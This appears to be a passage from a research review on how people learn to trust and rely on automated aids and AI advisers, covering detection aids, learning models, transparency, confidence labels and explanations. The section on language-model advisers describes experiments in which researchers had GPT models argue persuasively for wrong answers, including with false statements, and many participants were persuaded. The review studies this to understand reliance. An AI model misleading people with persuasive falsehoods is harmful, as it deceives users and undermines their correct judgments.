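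The students also distinguished between an aid's alarms and its silences. The aid with the worst alarms had the most accurate silences. These were right 96 per cent of the time, and by the last quarter of the session students accepted 66 per cent of them without checking. For the aid with the best alarms, the corresponding figures were 75 and 40 per cent. The two aids differed by only 8 points in overall accuracy, so a single reliance score for each would have hidden most of what students had learned. Trust ratings, which students gave on one slider after every trial, did not change significantly over the session, even though behaviour did.

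### Advisers and triggers

Two people may follow an aid equally often even though one considers its advice along with the other evidence and the other responds to the advice itself. Loft looked for this difference in the air traffic experiment, which compared aids that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time. The better aid had larger effects on people's choices and response times, and people trusted it more.

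The analysis used an evidence-accumulation model, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, as in the diffusion lens model. Suppose an aid tells a controller that two aircraft are in conflict. If the aid acts as an adviser, its message affects how the controller processes the aircraft's positions and speeds, but the evidence still comes from the aircraft. If the aid acts as a trigger, the message itself counts as evidence and pushes the controller toward answering "conflict", perhaps before the controller has worked out where the aircraft are going. It is hard to tell these processes apart using choices alone, so the model also has to fit response times.

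Participants mainly treated the 75 per cent aid as an adviser, but with the 95 per cent aid they accumulated evidence directly from its advice. Participants who did this more also tended to trust the aid more, although the correlation doesn't show which came first.

Correct answers that went against the aid's wrong advice also took longer than comparable answers given without an aid. A case-by-case score would count these answers as complete successes, but a controller with several conflicts to resolve might not have the extra time.

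### Learning from each outcome

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared several models of how people estimate an aid's reliability from a series of successes and failures. They used data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an aid in three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning; in one, it alternated between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships.

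The students' estimates moved toward the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The latest outcome also had a large effect. A standard model of learning, the delta rule, produces both patterns:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.03, one failure lowers an estimate of 80 per cent to about 78 per cent. With a rate of 0.35, it lowers the estimate to 52 per cent.

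The model that fitted best overall combines a slow and a fast delta rule. The person uses the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, and then uses the fast one. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35 and the average threshold was 31 percentage points. Suppose someone with these values starts with both estimates at 80 per cent. After one failure they report 78 per cent. After a second failure the slow estimate is 75 per cent and the fast one 34 per cent, so they report 34 per cent. A single success then brings the difference back below the threshold, and they return to the slow estimate, which is now 76 per cent.

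Few students behaved as if the aid had one fixed reliability and every past outcome counted equally. If the aid had succeeded in 90 of 100 cases and then failed ten times in a row, someone who reasoned that way would still estimate its reliability at about 82 per cent. Giving recent outcomes more weight is sensible when failures come in runs, as they might with a faulty sensor. It did not help in these experiments, because the aid made a fixed number of errors in each block of 8 or 10 ships, so a failure made the next classification slightly more likely to be right.

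The students also differed from one another. In the condition where reliability dropped temporarily from 90 to 70 per cent, a model with no learning fitted best for 47 per cent of the students whom Strickland and colleagues could classify. These students may have missed the change or not tried to follow it.

These results concern people's estimates of an aid's quality, not how much they rely on it. If reliance follows these estimates, people will rely on an aid too much just after it gets worse and too little just after it recovers. These errors can cancel out over a session, so average reliance could look well calibrated even if people relied on the aid too much or too little most of the time.

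People may also learn more from some errors than from others. Schuler cites Rice's suggestion that false alarms are more noticeable than missed threats. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) varied how noticeable an aid's errors were and how much experience people had with it. It assessed both the sensitivity and the calibration of their reliability estimates. Estimates can be sensitive but poorly calibrated. For example, someone who rates a 60 per cent reliable aid at 70 per cent and a 90 per cent reliable aid at 80 per cent can tell which is better but is wrong about the reliability of both.

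### Comparing one's own accuracy with the aid's

When a person should use an aid depends on both how good the aid is and how well the person would do alone. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, gave people an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, and told them so. The aid was equally accurate on easy and hard images, but people did worse on the hard ones. In most of the experiments, they judged which way a field of dots was moving, and were right about 95 per cent of the time on easy images and 52 per cent on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to ignore the aid on easy images and follow it on hard ones.

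In the first experiments, with 55 people judging mammograms and 32 judging dots, the aid's advice appeared automatically. People overruled its mistakes on easy images. On hard images they scored about 60 per cent with its advice, although they could have scored 70 per cent by always following it.

In the second experiment, 162 people could choose whether to see the aid's advice, which appeared one second after they pressed a key. Half had practised only on easy images. The other half had also practised on hard ones, where they learned from feedback that they were right only 53 per cent of the time. This second group later asked for advice on 40 per cent of hard images, and the first group on 30 per cent. Both groups asked on only 8 per cent of easy images. Learning how badly they did alone therefore made people rely on the aid more, but only on images where it was better than they were.

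Much of this selectivity may not have required people to compare accuracies. They could presumably tell when they couldn't see which way the dots were moving, and might have asked for help then however accurate the aid was. Testing this would require varying the aid's accuracy on hard images, but Liang and colleagues kept it at 70 per cent.

People still used the aid too little. In the third experiment, the researchers told half of the 65 participants outright that they could get 70 per cent of the hard images right by using the aid. This group asked for advice on 56 per cent of hard images and the others on 47 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants said they wanted to compete with the aid, and others may have wanted to practise. When participants asked for advice on a hard image, they usually took it.

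People who saw the aid fail on easy images in their first 20 trials later used it for hard images about as much as others did. In the ship experiments, people reacted strongly to single failures, but they were estimating the aid's reliability, whereas the participants here already knew it. Liang and colleagues suggest that people tolerated the errors because they had expected some.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered in a face-matching experiment. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Most people improved with the system, and those whose trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves improved more. On average,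 people using the system still did worse than the system alone, although a few reached 100 per cent. The system was much better at the task than most people are, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have made them more accurate.

### Language-model advisers that are always wrong

Unlike an alarm, a language model can produce arguments for its answer. These might help people recognise bad advice, or they might make it more convincing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this in four experiments.

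Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

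The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false statements if necessary. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The main measure was the share of participants who then adopted the adviser's answer, which is a switch fraction with one case per person.

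The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, used the older OpenAI model GPT-4.5. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. Some of them also saw a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. This time the fifth question was one participants had answered correctly with great confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it.

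The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants given the same instructions. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Their fifth question was one they had been confident about, rightly or wrongly.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Persuaded if the adviser had always been right | Persuaded if it had been right half the time | Persuaded if it had never been right |
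|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback relied much more on a language model that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but without feedback the model's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser.

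Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it when they see errors, rather than building it from successes. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it. But the third experiment suggests that successes also matter. Feedback lowered reliance on the adviser that was always wrong from 48 to 21 per cent and raised reliance on the one that was always right from 38 to 67 per cent. With roughly 50 people in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

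That increase did harm because the adviser with the perfect record was wrong on the fifth question. Two-thirds of the people who had correctly learned that it was reliable gave up a right answer because of its advice. Their reliance matched the adviser's record but was still inappropriate on this question.

In the first experiment, 61 per cent of people followed the adviser on the fifth question, having just watched the adviser fail four times. That figure probably overstates the adviser's influence, because people were so unsure of the question that, by the researchers' estimate, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, 21 per cent followed the discredited adviser, which was not significantly more than the roughly 3 per cent expected by chance.

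### Noticing errors without doubting the adviser

In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the adviser that was always right persuaded 83 per cent of the people without feedback who disagreed with it, and the one that was always wrong persuaded 53 per cent. Many people evidently resisted false arguments on questions they felt sure about. But this did not make them more sceptical of the adviser by the fifth conversation, when the two advisers persuaded 90 and 89 per cent respectively.

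Agreement rose with the adviser's quality over the first four conversations, but the difference seems to have come from the arguments. A researcher who measured only agreement might have mistaken it for calibrated reliance. When Jones and colleagues combined the first two experiments, true answers were already more persuasive than false ones in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record. In the third experiment, one-line hints without feedback were no more persuasive when they were true.

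People's answers about the adviser sometimes followed its quality when their behaviour did not. At the end of the second experiment, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right in the first four conversations and 4.0 for each of the other two. In the fourth experiment, people's estimates of how often human advisers erred also followed the advisers' records, but their reliance on them did not. The questionnaires showed a difference that the behavioural measure missed, though people may have thought about the adviser's record only when the survey asked them to.

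### Why the human advisers gained less from a good record

Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent of the time. A perfect record greatly increased agreement with the model but had almost no effect on agreement with the human advisers.

The label is unlikely to explain this, because nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had. Most recognised the language model, but 53 per cent of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who thought it was human. The messages differed more, with the model's being about four times as long. When arguing for the right answer, the model made false statements in about 5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for the human advisers, one of whom claimed that Mount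 Everest isn't even a mile tall. Such errors may have made participants less willing to accept the human advisers' correct answers.

These human advisers were ordinary participants defending answers they often didn't believe, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would respond to a doctor or an engineer with a good record.

### What feedback explains

Some earlier experiments found that people could recognise good advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues mention one by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events. An adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 was clearly unreliable, but it is much harder to judge an adviser from an answer of "A" or "B".

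People who know something about a subject can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. An operator who is right about 80 per cent of contacts will agree with a 90 per cent aid on 74 per cent of them and with a 50 per cent aid on 50 per cent, if their errors are unrelated. An operator who is right half the time will agree with either aid on half of the contacts, and so cannot tell the two apart this way. Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in the second position. Participants had been wrong about half of the questions in the first four conversations, and the adviser disagreed with them on half, so feedback was almost their only way to find out how good the adviser was. Feedback may matter less to people who know their subject.

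People with plenty of feedback still fall short, so a lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Schuler's students had 100 outcomes to learn from, and participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments also knew the aid's accuracy. In *Leaving money on the table*, the shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid. Feedback seems to help people tell good aids from bad ones, but using a good aid well also requires them to know how much worse they do without it and, when they do worse, to give up their own answer.

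The size of the difference between aids also matters. Jones and colleagues compared advisers with four successes out of four and none out of four, which is an obvious contrast. Over four cases, an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of a perfect record, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time has a 32 per cent chance. A user would need to see many more outcomes to tell these two aids apart. Participants in these experiments also had no money at stake, and the adviser's wrong answers were deliberate attempts to mislead them. An aid that makes unintentional mistakes might argue for its wrong answers less skilfully, or might give no sign that they were wrong.

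## Whether information about the aid improves reliance

People need many outcomes to learn how good an aid is, and in some jobs they rarely find out which advice was right. Designers could tell them instead. A display can give the aid's overall accuracy, show how the aid reached its estimate, or state how confident it is in the present case. (Lens-model meta-information can cover both accuracy and method.)

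These kinds of information can correct different errors. In the earlier example of 40 disagreements, an operator who always followed the aid got 76 of 100 contacts right, and one who followed it over the ocean but not near the coast got 84. An explanation showing that the aid handles coastal traffic badly could help an operator reach 84, and so could a confidence rating that drops near the coast. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every contact, so it can change how often people agree with the aid but can't help them tell right advice from wrong.

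### Disclosing the aid's accuracy

An early test involved combat identification systems, which soldiers use to avoid firing on their own side. These systems report any target without a working transponder as "unknown", and it could be hostile, neutral or friendly. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without such an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

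The researchers measured reliance by how much people's response bias, or threshold for answering, changed between conditions. Suppose a soldier has a *d*′ of 1, and hostile and friendly targets are equally common overall. If two-thirds of "unknown" targets are hostile, the soldier should shift the threshold for these targets by 0.69 toward answering "hostile"; if four-fifths are hostile, by 1.39. A soldier who doesn't know the proportion can't know which shift is correct.

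Participants' response bias varied more appropriately with the aid's reliability when they knew how reliable it was. This suggests that disclosure helps people give an aid the right overall weight, but the evidence is not strong because each group had only about 12 people. Belief in the aid's reliability did not correlate with reliance, which is puzzling because people who believed the aid was more reliable also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more.

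Disclosure can also stop people from copying an aid's bias. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an automated system helped people look for mines. When the system's false-alarm rate was high, participants who did not know the rate were more willing to report a mine, even though mines were no more common. Those who knew the rate hardly changed their threshold for reporting one.

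In most studies of AI advice, telling people how accurate the AI is changes how often they agree with it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, review several experiments in which people agreed more with an AI when its stated accuracy was higher. In one of these, by Yin and colleagues, the accuracy that people observed during the task also affected agreement. An experiment on loan applications found no significant effect of stated accuracy.

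Even people who know that an aid is good may not follow it enough, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments with hard images. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing its predictions, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing explanations, which made them more confident. If the AI was right on 76 per cent of these cases, participants would have gained about 26 percentage points by copying it. However, it may have been less accurate on these cases, and the published statistics imply only about 27 participants.

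### Showing how the aid reached its advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested explanations and confidence ratings together. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. They had to weigh travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and adjust these for conditions such as rain. An aid called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. After each mission, the students learned whether it had been right.

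For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed the scores the Recommender had calculated and the conditions it had allowed for. Whenever its advice was wrong, the Recommender had missed a condition or miscalculated a condition's effect, so students could find the mistake by comparing the fuller display with the map. They couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake, because the Recommender also made harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions where its advice was right.

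| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average *d*′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The students agreed with the Recommender more often when they had the fuller display, but they also became better at telling right advice from wrong. With that display they accepted 91 per cent of the right advice and 27 per cent of the wrong advice. If they had only become readier to agree, they would have accepted about 37 per cent of the wrong advice while accepting the same share of the right advice.

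Some of this improvement may have had little to do with the advice, because the fuller display also adjusted the scores, which was otherwise part of the students' work. That might have helped them even without a recommendation. In practice missions without the aid, the students were right about 83 per cent of the time. They did no better with the less transparent display, and reached about 86.5 per cent with the fuller one. The comparison with practice is rough, since the students had less experience at that stage.

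Transparency does not always have this effect. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on managing several uninhabited vehicles, in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell it from correct advice. They suggest that people may not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

What people are told about an aid may affect how closely they check its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared aids that were right 65 and 90 per cent of the time. The researchers told participants that errors might be "relatively common" with the first aid, and described the second as "highly reliable" but not perfect. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the poorer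 aid but not from the better one. People who expect an aid to be right may see little reason to check it, so telling them it is accurate could undo some of the benefit of transparency. However, the aids differed in both reliability and description, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered.

### Showing the aid's confidence

In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, 67 of the students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence. The label was "highly confident" in half of the missions, where the Recommender was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" in the other half, where it was right 60 per cent of the time. The students knew that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence. Their average *d*′ was 1.98, compared with 1.99 for students who did not see the labels.

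The students did respond to the labels, though. The table compares their results with those of an ideal user, calculated with the signal detection model described earlier. The ideal user is right 83 per cent of the time without the aid and makes errors that are unrelated to the aid's.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident", students | 87% | 26% |
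| "Somewhat confident", ideal user | 88% | 23% |
| "Highly confident", students | 91% | 36% |
| "Highly confident", ideal user | 98% | 58% |

The students came close to the ideal when the Recommender was less confident, but they were too sceptical when it was highly confident. Wrong advice is so rare at high confidence that the ideal user accepts over half of it. The students were right in about 88 per cent of the missions with highly confident advice, and would have been right in 90 per cent if they had always followed it.

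Even the ideal user would also gain little from the labels, being right 86.5 per cent of the time without them and 88.1 per cent with them. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a benefit smaller than 1.6 points, so the result is weak evidence against confidence ratings in general.

Ratings that separate good advice from bad more sharply may be more useful. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good policy there but would have been a bad one with a Recommender whose low-confidence advice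 was still right 60 per cent of the time. In other experiments that found benefits from graded alarms, participants had a second task, which left them less time to check each alarm themselves and so perhaps made a rating more useful.

A wrong confidence rating can also do harm. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), some people saw an AI's confidence and others saw only its decision. Those who saw its confidence were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident, and less likely to do so when its confidence was appropriate. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) links overconfidence to misuse (relying on the AI too much) and underconfidence to disuse (relying on it too little), both of which reduced the accuracy people gained from using the AI.

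Cau and Spano's experiment shows that people can respond strongly to an AI's confidence even when it is a misleading guide to whether the AI is right. Their 288 participants judged eight loan applications, most of them with help from an AI. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4, and people found those decisions easier. But in the applications that Cau and Spano selected, the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and in three of the four low-confidence ones. Everyone who had the AI's help was also told that its accuracy was 83 per cent, its result on test data, although it was right on only five of these eight applications. Because they all saw the same figure, the experiment does not show what effect it had.

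### Explanations that raise agreement

The Recommender's fuller display let students find its mistakes, but many explanations only list what influenced the AI. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared such explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated the chance that each of ten speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned each couple's decision before moving on to the next couple.

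Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy in the first experiment, but not detectably in the second. The charts had smaller and less consistent effects on the weight of advice, and no detectable effect on accuracy.

The published counts suggest that neither charts nor feedback made people more selective. In all six combinations of the two, between 71 and 73 per cent of people's revisions brought their estimates closer to the truth. Feedback did change the size of the revisions. Among people without charts, it increased the average improvement from 31 to 43 per cent when a revision helped, and the average worsening from 62 to 72 per cent when a revision did harm. Since the AI was more accurate than the participants on average, moving further toward it usually made their estimates more accurate.

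Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which might be easier to evaluate than a chart. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time, and explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People agreed with the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but no style of explanation had a detectable effect on accuracy. Agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, a five-point rise in agreement for both would raise accuracy by only two points, which would be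 hard to detect. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. With explanations, people followed 74.6 per cent of right advice, up from 69.9 per cent. They overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice, down from 40.0 per cent, but this drop was too small to be statistically clear. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations increased appropriate reliance, because they count every correct final decision as appropriate. They found no improvement by the stricter standard of telling right advice from wrong.

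Showing separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications had a clearer drawback. People followed more of the right advice (74.7 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent).

Cau and Spano compared four styles of explanation and found no clear difference in accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change for the AI to reach a different decision, were the most promising. In an exploratory analysis, they had a more favourable effect on agreement when the AI was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that they helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. But this was one of many comparisons, and each person saw only three wrong predictions. People also found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than charts of the AI's reasons, so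 the explanations users like may not be the ones that help them most.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations seem more likely to improve discrimination when people can check them, as Fok and Weld argue. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the underlying computer code. The code contains the same analysis, but most people would find it harder to read. Participants rated single claims, and people might check less carefully when they have a decision to make.

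*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar benefit for decisions. People and AI systems answered questions together, and explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. It may have been easier for the AI to point to specific evidence when its answer was right. If so, the presence of such evidence would help people choose when to switch even if they never checked it, but only while the AI could not produce equally specific evidence for wrong answers.
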